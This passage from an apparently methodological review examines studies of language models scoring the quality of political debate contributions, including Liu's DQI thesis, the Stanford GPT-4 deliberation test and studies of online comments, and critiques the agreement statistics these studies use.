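Liu encountered this problem with real speeches in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, finished in June 2026. The thesis used 200 contributions of 20 to 200 words from House of Commons debates on public safety. Liu and a trained collaborator each coded all 200 for three criteria of the DQI. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B then did the same. Each model scored every speech five times, and the final score was the median of the four models' medians. All the agreement figures below give partial credit for near misses.

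| Criterion | The two humans | Models and lead coder (Liu) | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | AC1 0.78, kappa 0.12 | AC1 0.74, kappa 0.10 | AC1 0.87, kappa 0.57 |
| Respect for groups | AC1 0.94, kappa 0.25 | AC1 0.89, kappa 0.23 | AC1 0.93, kappa 0.40 |
| Counterarguments | AC1 0.48, kappa 0.05 | AC1 0.48, kappa 0.10 | AC1 0.76, kappa 0.17 |

Before any coding, Liu registered weighted kappa as the main statistic, with AC1 as a safeguard in case the codes were skewed. They were skewed, so Liu made AC1 the main statistic and reported kappa beside it. Liu discloses the change in the thesis, but the conclusions depend on it.

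The AC1 of 0.94 for respect for groups provides very little information because the lead coder gave 178 of the 200 speeches the neutral code. By Gwet's standard formula, a program that gave every speech that code would also reach 0.94 against the lead coder, which is higher than the four models scored.

The thesis uses an equivalence test to decide whether the models could stand in for a human coder. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference and may miss a real one if the sample is small. An equivalence test requires the researcher to set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. Liu set this limit at 0.10. For each criterion, Liu subtracted the AC1 between the two humans from the AC1 between the models and the lead coder, then used 1,000 random resamples of the speeches to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the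 difference. The models passed if the whole interval lay between −0.10 and +0.10.

They passed on all three criteria. The difference was −0.04 for justification (interval −0.07 to −0.01), −0.05 for respect (−0.08 to −0.03) and 0.00 for counterarguments (−0.06 to +0.06).

This result is fragile, because comparing a model with human coders can show that it is as good as they are only if they agree with each other. With kappa in place of AC1, the three differences would also be small (−0.02, −0.02 and +0.05), but the two humans' kappa on counterarguments was only 0.05. A model that assigned codes at random would have a kappa of about 0, which is well within 0.10 of that.

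The AC1 figures do not match the counts that Liu published. On counterarguments, the models and the lead coder gave the same code to 45% of speeches and neighbouring codes, which earn half credit, to another 21.5%, for a weighted agreement of 0.56. Under Gwet's weighted formula, chance agreement for these codes is 0.47, because near misses also earn some credit by chance. This gives an AC1 of about 0.17, whereas the thesis reports 0.48. The same calculation for the two humans gives about 0.29. The difference of −0.12 is outside the limit, so the models fail on counterarguments. On the other two criteria, the recalculated differences are about −0.06, still inside the limit, though the intervals around them might not be.

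The result also depends on which coder the models are compared with. In an appendix, Liu repeated the test with the second coder. The models agreed with this coder more than the lead coder did, by 0.09 on justification (interval 0.05 to 0.13) and by 0.29 on counterarguments (0.19 to 0.38). Liu's rule treats too much agreement as a failure because it could mean the models are using only a few safe codes, so in this test they fail on two of the three criteria.

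Liu's explanation, that the lead coder was unusually generous, is plausible. The lead coder gave 95 speeches the top code for counterarguments, and the second coder gave it to 2. On 85 speeches, the lead coder chose the top code and the second coder chose the bottom one. The codebook did not specify whether a speaker who answers an objection nobody has raised is engaging with a counterargument, and on one such speech the models returned all three possible codes. Liu concludes that the models could code justification and respect on their own, but that people should check the counterargument codes until somebody rewrites the criterion.

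The conclusion about counterarguments seems right. On justification, the best evidence is the models' respectable kappa of 0.57 with the second coder, who had not written the codebook and so, like the models, relied on its text. But the second coder and the lead coder had a kappa of only 0.12, and Liu could not recruit a third rater, so it is unknown which of the two a third person would agree with.

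### Consistent scores and correct scores

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistent each model's scores were across repeated runs and how closely they matched human scores. The study took the 320 debate texts that three experts had scored on the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues, and recruited 108 students to score them with simplified definitions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 scored each argument at least three times on every dimension. Both models are now long out of date, but the study shows how much a model's consistency can differ from its agreement with people.

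| Who agrees with whom | Overall alpha |
|---|---|
| Three experts with each other | 0.40 |
| Three students with each other | 0.37 |
| Three runs of GPT-3.5 | 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the prompt |
| Three runs of PaLM 2, asked only for a score | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Three runs of PaLM 2, asked for an explanation too | 0.76 to 0.78 |

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that the models rate arguments more consistently than people do. The comparison is not quite fair, because it matches repeated runs of one model with ratings from three different people. The human equivalent of a repeated run is one person scoring the same argument again a month later, which the study did not test. The students' agreement figure is also somewhat too high, because when an argument had more than three ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed most.

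Agreement between the models and people was lower and varied much more. PaLM 2 did better than GPT-3.5, and its alpha reached 0.71 on the best dimensions, appropriateness and global relevance. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency, which concern whether an argument gives enough support and answers enough objections.

Even the 0.71 probably overstates the agreement to expect on a real forum. The researchers calculated these figures only for arguments on which all three people had given the same score, which left between 53 and 136 arguments per dimension for the experts. Those are likely to be the clearest cases, and a grader for a real forum has to score the unclear ones too. PaLM 2 also gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content rules blocked arguments that were offensive or dealt with graphic topics. Alpha skips missing scores,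 so a model can leave a forum's most heated comments unscored without changing its agreement figure.

### Adding model ratings to human ones

The study also reports that adding PaLM 2's ratings to the experts' ratings significantly improves agreement, and it recommends using such models this way. Most of the improvement is an arithmetic effect of repeated runs.

Take three people whose agreement with each other is 0.4 for every pair. Add five identical runs of a model that agrees with each person at only 0.3. There are now eight "raters" and 28 pairs. Three pairs consist of two people and agree at 0.4. Fifteen pairs consist of a person and a run, and agree at 0.3. The other ten pairs consist of two runs and agree perfectly. The average is

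(3 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.3 + 10 × 1) / 28 = 0.56

Average agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.56, even though the model agrees with people less than they agree with each other. With enough copies of the model, the average would approach 1. The next table compares this invented case with the results Mirzakhmedova and colleagues got when they added runs of PaLM 2 to the three experts' ratings.

| Runs added | Invented case, average agreement | PaLM 2 and the experts, alpha |
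|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The two columns show the same pattern. The row with one added run is the informative one because it contains no two runs of the same model. In that row, the experts' alpha fell by a small but statistically significant amount. PaLM 2 therefore agreed with the experts slightly less than they agreed with each other, by a rough estimate 0.34 against 0.40. This is a good result for a model of that age, but adding it did not improve agreement. GPT-3.5 matched people less well, and its first added run lowered the experts' alpha to about 0.3.

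Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that repeated runs of a model behave like separate raters, and that the high agreement between runs may be evidence against this. A researcher who wants to include a model among the raters should first combine its runs into one score per contribution, such as the median, and count the model as one rater.

### Whether a model may replace a rater

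Whether a kappa of 0.4 between a model and a reference rating is good enough for an organiser to use the model depends on how well people agree on the same criterion. It could be excellent where people reach 0.3 and poor where they reach 0.8. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a yes-or-no test of whether the model would be as good a choice as recruiting another human rater.

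The test needs at least three people who have scored the same contributions, usually 50 to 100 of them. The researcher leaves out one person, say Ruth, and checks for each contribution whether Ruth or the model came closer to the others' scores. The researcher then calculates the percentage of contributions on which the model did at least as well as Ruth, and the percentage on which Ruth did at least as well as the model. A margin is subtracted from Ruth's percentage, and the model beats her if its own percentage is significantly higher than the result. The researcher repeats the comparison with each of the other raters, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the people.

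The margin is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are trained, and 0.2 if they are experts, because experts cost the most. The choice of margin can decide whether the model beats a rater. Suppose that out of 100 comments the model is closer on 30, Ruth is closer on 30, and they tie on 40, so they perform equally well. With a margin of 0.2 the model beats her (p = 0.006), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.10), because 100 comments are too few to rule out a disadvantage of that size. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore report the margin and the reason for it.

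A model can do well without agreeing exactly with any one rater. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on a numerical scale, the ideal model always gives the average of the human scores. On every contribution, such a model would be at least as close to the other raters as any person left out would be. If only the order of the contributions matters, the researcher can convert all the scores to ranks and run the same test on those.

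Skewed scores are a problem here too. In one dataset, experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, and 89% of their scores were 5. Only Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly 5s, passed on this criterion. Better models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. Yet across all the criteria in that dataset, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each criterion separately and giving more weight to contributions with rare scores. Including four scored examples in the prompt also helped the better models use the scale as the experts did.

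A researcher could also make the test easier by choosing careless human raters, since a model can outperform them without being good. The results should therefore always include how much the human raters agreed with each other.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test that covers recent models. It calculates alpha from three human ratings of each contribution, then recalculates it with the model's rating in place of one of the three, and repeats this on many random resamples. The model passes if it is clear that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. If human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by at most 0.06. The same people do not have to rate every contribution, which makes the test practical for a forum where volunteers each score a few comments. About 100 contributions are often enough.

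Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but with the standard prompt none passed it on persuasion, the dataset closest to argument quality. Alpha among the human raters on persuasion was 0.31. Replacing one person with a model reduced it to 0.18 at best, to 0.15 with GPT-5.6 Terra and to 0.06 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include the agreement between the two remaining people, so the models' agreement with people must have been even lower.

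One of the image datasets has known correct labels, which argument quality never does, so it provides some direct evidence that the test gives the right answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test stops working when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

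Unlike Liu's equivalence test, both of these tests accept a model that agrees with people more than people agree with each other. This makes sense when the aim is one dependable score per contribution, but not when the researcher wants to preserve real differences of opinion about what makes a contribution good, since a model that always matched the majority would pass easily. In that case, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of raters. On ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. To test a model this way for a forum, an organiser needs at least three raters from each group for every comment in the test, which multiplies the human work. Even then, the test cannot detect a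 mistake that the model and the human raters both make.

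## The Stanford test of GPT-4 against eight human raters

Liu tested models on parliamentary speeches, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used texts from debate websites. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* is the most direct test on online deliberation. Stanford researchers tested GPT-4 on contributions from their own video platform and finished the paper in August 2024, when they could still call the model state of the art. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by November OpenAI was also retiring GPT-4o and GPT-5. An organiser therefore can't repeat the test with the same model, and the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would grade. The study is still useful for its design and for showing how much people disagree about this kind of material.

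### The platform and the contributions

The platform follows Deliberative Polling, a format in which a representative sample of people discuss an issue in small groups and then question experts. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes how software moderates the discussions. Each topic opens with a short audio or video introduction, and arguments for and against the proposals stay on the screen. Participants queue to speak for up to 45 seconds each. At the end, each group votes on two questions to send to the experts. The platform transcribes speech as people talk. In 2020 it used a Google tool for this, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

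The contributions came from "Shaping Our Future", an event in May 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. The researchers counted 583 participants in 116 rooms, who discussed climate change in one session and voting systems in another. They dropped introductions, the part where groups wrote their questions, and anything shorter than 100 characters. That left 6,232 contributions averaging 514 characters, or roughly 90 words. From these, the researchers randomly drew 15 contributions by men and 15 by women.

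Raters scored their agreement with four statements about each contribution, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and gave a one-sentence reason for each score. The first three criteria below come from research on student discussions in online courses. The researchers added the fourth to learn how contributions fit together in a conversation.

| Criterion | "This statement..." |
|---|---|
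| Justification | "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point" |
| Novelty | "introduces novel ideas, perspectives, or solutions" |
| Expansion | "builds on top of the previous statements and the proposal" |
| Potential | "raises points which will likely improve the quality of the following discussion" |

"Justification" has a very different meaning in the Stanford study than in the DQI. The story of the van accident on Mill Street, probably a 1 on the DQI, should get a 4 or 5 in the Stanford study because it is an anecdote. The clean-air comment, a 2 on the DQI, contains no example or anecdote, so a literal reader of the Stanford criterion would give it a 1 or 2. The study is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 can apply the DQI's criterion.

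GPT-4 received the topic, everything people had said on it so far, and the contribution to grade. The prompt included a warning that the transcript came from a noisy speech-to-text system. The researchers used a separate request for each criterion, which limits the halo effect, but they had GPT-4 give the score before the reason. They had refined the prompt's wording by trying it on ten randomly chosen contributions.

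### Two rounds of human rating

The eight human raters were research assistants who worked with the lab but not on this project. The researchers split them at random into two groups of four. In the first round, each group rated a different set of 15 contributions. In the second round, the groups swapped sets, so all eight rated all 30 contributions.

The raters also judged the scores given by GPT-4 and by other raters. In the first round, they marked GPT-4's score and reason for each contribution from 1 to 5. In the second, they rated a contribution themselves and then marked five scores with reasons, one from GPT-4 and four from the other group of raters, in random order. They never knew which score came from the model.

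This design saves effort, but it makes the human ratings less independent. Before the second round, every rater had already read GPT-4's scores and reasons for 15 other contributions, and may have picked up its standards. During the second round, they also kept seeing four colleagues' scores. Both kinds of exposure could make raters agree more with GPT-4 and with each other. Anyone who copies the design should collect all the human ratings before showing any rater a model's scores or reasons.

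### How far the raters agreed

The study measures human agreement with a statistic called r*wg, which compares the spread of people's scores with the spread that random scoring would produce:

r*wg = 1 − (average variance of the scores for one contribution) / (variance of random scores)

Random scores on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3. The squared distances of the five possible scores from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance of random scores is their average, 2. An agreement value of 1 means that the raters always agreed, and 0 means that their scores for the same contribution were as spread out as random ones. O'Neill (2017) explains in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* that negative values are also meaningful, because they occur when raters split into camps near opposite ends of the scale.

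| Criterion | r*wg | Average variance among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.519 | 0.96 |
| Novelty | 0.449 | 1.10 |
| Expansion | 0.605 | 0.79 |
| Potential | 0.496 | 1.01 |

The variances follow from the formula. For justification, the variance is (1 − 0.519) × 2, or 0.96. Eight raters who gave a contribution 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 would have a variance of about that size. By a common rule of thumb, agreement was moderate on justification and expansion and weak on novelty and potential. Such rules have little basis. O'Neill traces the best-known cutoff for this family of statistics, 0.70, to what amounted to a phone call.

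These values are not comparable with kappa or alpha, because r*wg does not measure whether raters can tell one contribution from another. If every rater tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4 for each contribution, the variance would be 0.25 and r*wg would be 0.875, or "strong agreement", although the scores would contain no information about quality. O'Neill notes that agreement also tends to look higher when the average score is near an end of the scale, where there is less room to differ. That may have raised the values for expansion and potential, where people's average score was 3.79.

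### How many human raters GPT-4 was worth

The researchers compared GPT-4 with every individual rater, pair and group of three, checking which came closer to the average rating of the remaining people. For a pair, this was the average of the other six.

GPT-4 came closer than single raters more than half the time on all four criteria. It also beat pairs of raters on novelty, expansion and potential, but lost to them on justification. Groups of three beat it on all four criteria. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted how many groups GPT-4 beat on a majority of contributions.

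Larger groups are more accurate because their members' errors partly cancel. If raters err independently and one rater's error has variance v, the average of g raters has error variance v / g. The rater variances above therefore show roughly how accurate each group size was.

| Criterion | Error variance of one rater | Of a pair | Of a group of three | Largest group GPT-4 beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
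| Justification | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.32 | One |
| Novelty | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | Two |
| Expansion | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.26 | Two |
| Potential | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 | Two |

Judged by average squared error, GPT-4 was probably about as accurate as a group of two to three human raters on novelty, expansion and potential, and as one to two raters on justification. These are approximations, because the researchers counted wins and did not average squared errors.

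Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) define this idea formally in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. A model's "rater equivalence" is the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the model. It can be a fraction, so 1.96 raters means two people for 96% of the items and one person for the rest. They also show that a test with few items tends to overestimate it. Going from one rater to two removes half of the error variance, but adding a third removes only another sixth of the original. If chance raises a model's score slightly on 30 contributions, its rater equivalence therefore rises by more than it would fall if chance lowered the score by the same amount.

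Resnick and colleagues would also question using a group's average as the reference rating. They recommend scoring a model against one person at a time and averaging the results when disagreement reflects real differences of judgment. GPT-4 beat single raters at predicting a group's average, which a cautious grader can often do well.

GPT-4's success on potential may partly come from staying near the average score. The study does not compare GPT-4 with a constant score or report a correlation between its scores and people's. A grader that gave every contribution a 4 for potential, without reading any, would be only 0.21 above people's average of 3.79. Its average squared error would be smaller than that of a pair of human raters if the contributions' underlying quality, as people see it, had a standard deviation below about 0.68. That is plausible, since GPT-4's own scores for potential had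 a standard deviation of just 0.70 when the researchers later ran it on three whole events.

This doubt applies less to justification. GPT-4's justification scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 across the same events, so it used most of the scale. Although it beat fewer human raters on justification than on potential, it could have been better at telling contributions apart on justification.

### Level shifts

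GPT-4's average scores differed from the human raters' on every criterion. They were lower for justification and novelty and higher for expansion and potential. The last two columns of the table show the difference separately for contributions by men and by women.

| Criterion | GPT-4 | People | Difference (95% interval) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 2.50 | 3.14 | −0.64 (−0.98 to −0.34) | −0.77 | −0.51 |
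| Novelty | 2.93 | 3.35 | −0.42 (−0.67 to −0.15) | −0.62 | −0.21 |
| Expansion | 4.03 | 3.79 | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) | +0.14 | +0.34 |
| Potential | 4.10 | 3.79 | +0.31 (0.04 to 0.54) | +0.44 | +0.18 |

The wording of the criterion may explain the largest shift. Under a literal reading, a contribution with good reasons but no example should get a low score for justification. GPT-4 may have scored such contributions this way, while the human raters gave some credit for the reasons. If so, the human raters misapplied the codebook, but the comparison counts the difference as GPT-4's error.

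The shift probably also explains why GPT-4 did worst on justification. A grader's average squared error is the square of its level shift plus the variance of its remaining errors. For justification, the squared shift is 0.64², or about 0.41, and GPT-4's average squared error was probably between 0.48 and 0.96. The shift therefore probably accounts for about 43% to 85% of that error.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the comparison after removing the shift, correcting each of GPT-4's scores by its average difference from people on the other 29 contributions. GPT-4 improved on every criterion and against every size of group, and it now beat groups of three on all but one criterion. Much of its earlier disadvantage therefore came from the shift. However, the new comparison somewhat favoured GPT-4, because the researchers did not correct the human raters' scores for strictness or generosity.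 The correction also needs human ratings, so an organiser without any cannot expect the better result.

The researchers describe the shifts as more or less consistent for men and women, though they match in direction and not in size. On novelty, GPT-4 scored men's contributions 0.62 below the human average and women's 0.21 below, a gap of 0.41. The published interval for the overall shift implies that a gap measured on 15 contributions from each group is uncertain by about half a point in either direction. The gap could easily be chance, but the data could not rule out a large bias, and the researchers call for further investigation.

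### Why raters preferred GPT-4's reasons

In the blind evaluation, people consistently rated GPT-4's scores and reasons higher than those of their colleagues. GPT-4 received 4 out of 5 or higher at least 70% of the time.

Part of this preference may be deserved, because GPT-4 was closer to the reference rating than a single person usually was. But raters saw each score together with its reason, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. A language model consistently writes fluent, relevant sentences, while each research assistant had to write 120 of them, four for each contribution, and some were probably hasty. Fluent wording might also have revealed the source, in which case the evaluation was not fully blind.

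On justification, GPT-4's scores were on average 0.64 points lower than people's, yet people still preferred its work. A reason such as "the speaker gives no example" may have reminded them what the criterion required and led them to accept that their own score had been too high, which is what an organiser would want from a model grader. But an organiser should worry that people might have accepted a score they would otherwise have rejected because the reason sounded confident.

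The Habermas Machine is a language-model system that drafts statements of common ground. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* recounts that people endorsed the system's statements more often than those of human mediators. Better writing could again be part of the reason.

The Stanford data could help settle this, because where GPT-4 and a person gave the same contribution the same score, any difference in marks must come from the explanation or its wording. A new study could go further by showing some raters only the scores, or by having a model rewrite all the explanations in one style. Until someone does this, the preference is good evidence that people find GPT-4's explanations acceptable, but weaker evidence that its scores are right.

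### Thirty contributions from one event

The study made 840 comparisons between GPT-4 and pairs of raters on each criterion, but these are far from independent because they all reuse the same 30 contributions and eight raters. The researchers give confidence intervals for the level shifts and the blind evaluation, but not for the share of comparisons that GPT-4 won, so it is unclear how many of the narrower wins would recur in a new sample.

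The raters all worked with one lab, and the researchers say such assistants are often familiar with deliberation. They may share assumptions about what a good contribution looks like, and the reference rating would also reflect those assumptions. Resnick and colleagues stress that raters should represent the population whose judgment matters. They cite earlier work in which algorithms that did well against one pool of raters did worse against another. A town that wants to know what its residents value in a discussion would need residents among the raters.

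The participants were also unusual. Stanford News (2021) described them as young adults, and they discussed national policy in American English. The researchers then applied GPT-4 to two events about bullying in virtual reality, without human ratings for either, and found lower average justification and novelty than in "Shaping Our Future". That comparison assumes that GPT-4's scores differ from human ratings by the same amount on both subjects, which may be true but can't be established from 30 contributions about climate and voting.

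The test excluded contributions shorter than 100 characters. This rule would have left out the shopkeeper's 69-character question about deliveries on Mill Street, although it prompted the most constructive part of the reply. The rule was sensible because short passages of transcribed speech are often unreliable and many concern technical problems. But a study of online climate discussions, summarised in The Living Library's *Automating the Analysis of Online Deliberation*, found that longer comments tended to get higher human scores for argumentation. The rule therefore probably removed many of the weakest contributions, and the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 would recognise them. This is a serious gap for text forums, where a one-line comment is often complete.

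### Why the researchers still want human checks

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable alternative to human raters, mainly because three raters per contribution would cost too much for most events. They then used its scores to study whether prompting people to speak reduces the quality of what they say. They also call GPT-4 a "reliable annotator", which is fair if "reliable" means consistent. In five repeated runs on the 30 contributions, the variance of its scores was 0.13 for justification and at most 0.08 on the other criteria, far below the variance among human raters.

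They nevertheless write that "ongoing human quality control may still be necessary", and give several reasons. Language models can be unpredictable, and consistency on 30 contributions does not guarantee it in other contexts. Small changes to a prompt can change the scores. Analysts have to watch for bias and may need to adjust the prompt over time. Using AI to judge what citizens say also raises questions of transparency and accountability, which a written reason for each score only partly answers.

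The researchers also warn that a prompt that works on one model may not work as expected on a later one. They suggest that running a model on one's own servers could reduce some of these risks, but would cost more and add complexity. Now that GPT-4 has been retired, anyone who wants to reuse their prompt has to choose a different model, whose level shifts are unknown until people rate some of the same contributions.

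## Agreement by quality criterion and type of discussion

GPT-4 did worst on justification in the Stanford test, and much of the gap came from a consistent offset between its scores and people's. Studies of online comments and of parliamentary speech also find that a model's agreement with people depends heavily on the criterion. These studies measured agreement in different ways, so their figures need some conversion before they can be compared.

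### Comments on television news

Stolwijk, Kroon and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Use Automated Approaches to Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?*, tested more than 50 automatic measures on 3,862 hand-coded comments. Viewers had posted the comments on YouTube and Twitter under videos from American television shows, including regular news, partisan talk shows and satire.

Coders decided whether each comment was uncivil (it contained, for example, insults, vulgarity or sarcasm), interactive (it acknowledged or answered another user) and rational (it gave background, evidence or reasoning). They also coded whether it was liberal or conservative, to measure the diversity of opinion.

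The study's supplement gives the language models' results on 3,089 of the comments as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the comments flagged by the model that people flagged too. Recall is the share of the comments flagged by people that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores for different criteria are not comparable, because F1 depends on how common a feature is. A program that flagged every comment would get an F1 of 0.66 for incivility, which about half the comments contained. For rationality, which 18% contained, it would get 0.30, the same as GPT-4o got.

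Kappa corrects for this, and the published precision and recall are enough to estimate it. The last three columns of the table show the estimated kappa between each model and the human codes.

| Feature | Comments with the feature | Human coders with each other (alpha) | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 49% | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Interactivity | 26% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
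| Rationality | 18% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Liberal | 21% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Conservative | 15% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

On incivility and political leaning, the models' agreement with human coders came fairly close to the coders' agreement with each other. On rationality, both were low. The models fell furthest short of the coders' level of agreement on interactivity.

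All these models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The researchers also used these 3,089 comments to choose their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, and choosing a model this way tends to overstate its performance.

### How the prompt changed the rationality scores

GPT-4o flagged about 4% of the comments as rational, while people flagged 18%. When it flagged a comment, people usually agreed (precision 0.80), but it missed about four in five of the comments that people considered rational (recall 0.19). The prompt may partly explain this, because it listed background, evidence and reasoning without making clear whether one of them was enough. A model that required all three would flag very few YouTube comments.

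The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B with a longer version that followed the human codebook almost word for word. This version used a separate prompt for each indicator of rationality, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards.

| Rationality prompt for Llama 3.1 70B | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short prompt | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.46 | about 10% |
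| Near-verbatim codebook | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.47 | about 52% |

The short and long prompts had similar F1 scores for rationality, but an organiser would report that a tenth of the comments were rational using one prompt and half using the other. Kappa did differ, at 0.39 for the short prompt and about 0.29 for the long one. The long prompts also had lower F1 scores on the other four features, so following the human codebook closely did not improve this model's agreement with the human coders.

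### Word lists and older classifiers

Before language models, researchers often measured incivility by counting words from a list. Stolwijk and colleagues tested six such lists on the remaining 773 comments. The most precise list was right 94% of the time when it flagged a comment but found only 12% of the uncivil ones, because people can insult each other without using a listed word. The best list found 49% of the uncivil comments.

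For rationality there was no suitable word list, so the researchers tried formulas for reading difficulty, formality and complexity of language, all of which performed badly. Only 11% of the comments that the formality score flagged were rational, compared with 19% of all 773 comments, so a study that used formality to measure rationality would have got its results backwards.

Conventional classifiers, which learn from word counts in hand-coded comments, were better. Their published results imply a kappa of about 0.35 on rationality, close to Llama's 0.39, but only about 0.33 on incivility, where Llama reached 0.51. These comparisons are rough because the classifiers and Llama scored different comments. They fit the conclusion in Stolwijk and colleagues' abstract that newer methods generally perform better, by a margin that depends on the concept.

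### Showing the whole conversation

The scores for interactivity were probably low because the prompt contained only the text of one comment, so the model could not determine whether "Yes, exactly" was a reply to another user or to the presenter of the video.

In the conference paper *What is a Good Conversation?*, Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues (2025) point out that theorists treat deliberative quality as a property of a whole exchange, while almost everyone who measures it scores one contribution at a time. They compared models that saw an entire conversation with models that saw its comments separately, using conversations from three online outlets. Models that saw the entire conversation judged its quality better, especially its reciprocity and respectfulness. The researchers also report that models performed about as well as human annotators.

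Seeing the preceding comment should help with grading respect as well as reciprocity. A grader may be able to detect swearing from a single comment but not contempt, because "Thanks, very helpful" is polite after a useful answer and sarcastic after an insult.

This finding concerns scores for conversations, but a model that grades single comments should get some of the same benefit from seeing earlier comments, as GPT-4 did in the Stanford test.

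The researchers also published adapters like AQuA's for measuring deliberative quality. They trained them on synthetic labels, which a model produced. The adapters spare other researchers the cost of a large model, but they will also have learned any mistakes in the labels.

### Emotion, humour and stories

Stolwijk and colleagues measured the traditional standards derived from Habermas. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, added the standards of type II deliberation, including emotion, humour and storytelling. They compared several open-weight models, chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements, and applied it to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X (formerly Twitter).

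They conclude that language models can reliably detect the type II features, even though these are rare and writers often only imply them. The expert raters of Wachsmuth and colleagues agreed least on emotional appeal, but they had to judge whether it made the audience more open to an argument. Noticing that a comment expresses anger or tells a story requires much less interpretation. Heinbach and Wilms's raters also agreed well when they only had to say whether a comment contained a personal story.

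Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects features this rare, so anyone who adopts a model for this purpose should check its precision and recall on each feature, in their own forum and language.

The results on X also show why keeping the criteria separate is useful. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational, constructive and oriented to the common good. Other users engaged more with each other and used more humour, but also expressed more negative emotion and were more often uncivil.

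These differences are probably real if the model makes mistakes equally often for both groups, because such errors make a difference look smaller. They would be less trustworthy if the model tended to mistake informal language for incivility, since public speakers probably write more formally. ZeMKI's *New Publication from ComAI P6 Project* (2026), a summary from the Bremen institute where two of the researchers work, suggests using such scores to decide where counterspeech (replies that push back against abuse) is needed. For that use, the model must be accurate on individual threads as well as on average.

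### Speeches in the US Congress

Parliamentary speeches are longer and more formal than online comments, and their speakers usually take turns. Bosley tested seven models on the DQI with more than 1,000 speeches from the 101st and 104th Congresses (1989–91 and 1995–97), on subjects such as abortion, health care and guns. Experts had coded the speeches years earlier, but the website with their codes had disappeared, so Bosley recovered the codes from a web archive and matched them to the speeches by hand. The test set was a random fifth of the speeches, about 200.

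With the best number of examples for each model, the models agreed with the experts in 54% to 68% of cases. These averages include participation, which every model got almost entirely right, presumably because members of Congress are rarely prevented from speaking. Without participation, the best model's agreement falls to about 63%. The two designers of the DQI agreed on 87% of the judgments that varied at all in their British debate. This is a demanding comparison, since they had invented the index and were coding a different debate, but it does not suggest that the models had reached the level of expert coders.

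Bosley nevertheless concludes that they did, using a conversion that does not work. Published studies typically report an alpha of 0.7 to 0.8 for human coders of the DQI. To compare average errors with these alphas, Bosley divides the error by 4, the largest possible difference on a scale from 0 to 4, and subtracts the result from 1. An average error of 1 point then corresponds to a reliability of 0.75, which is that of a good human coder, so the models' errors of about 0.5 points look better than a good human coder's.

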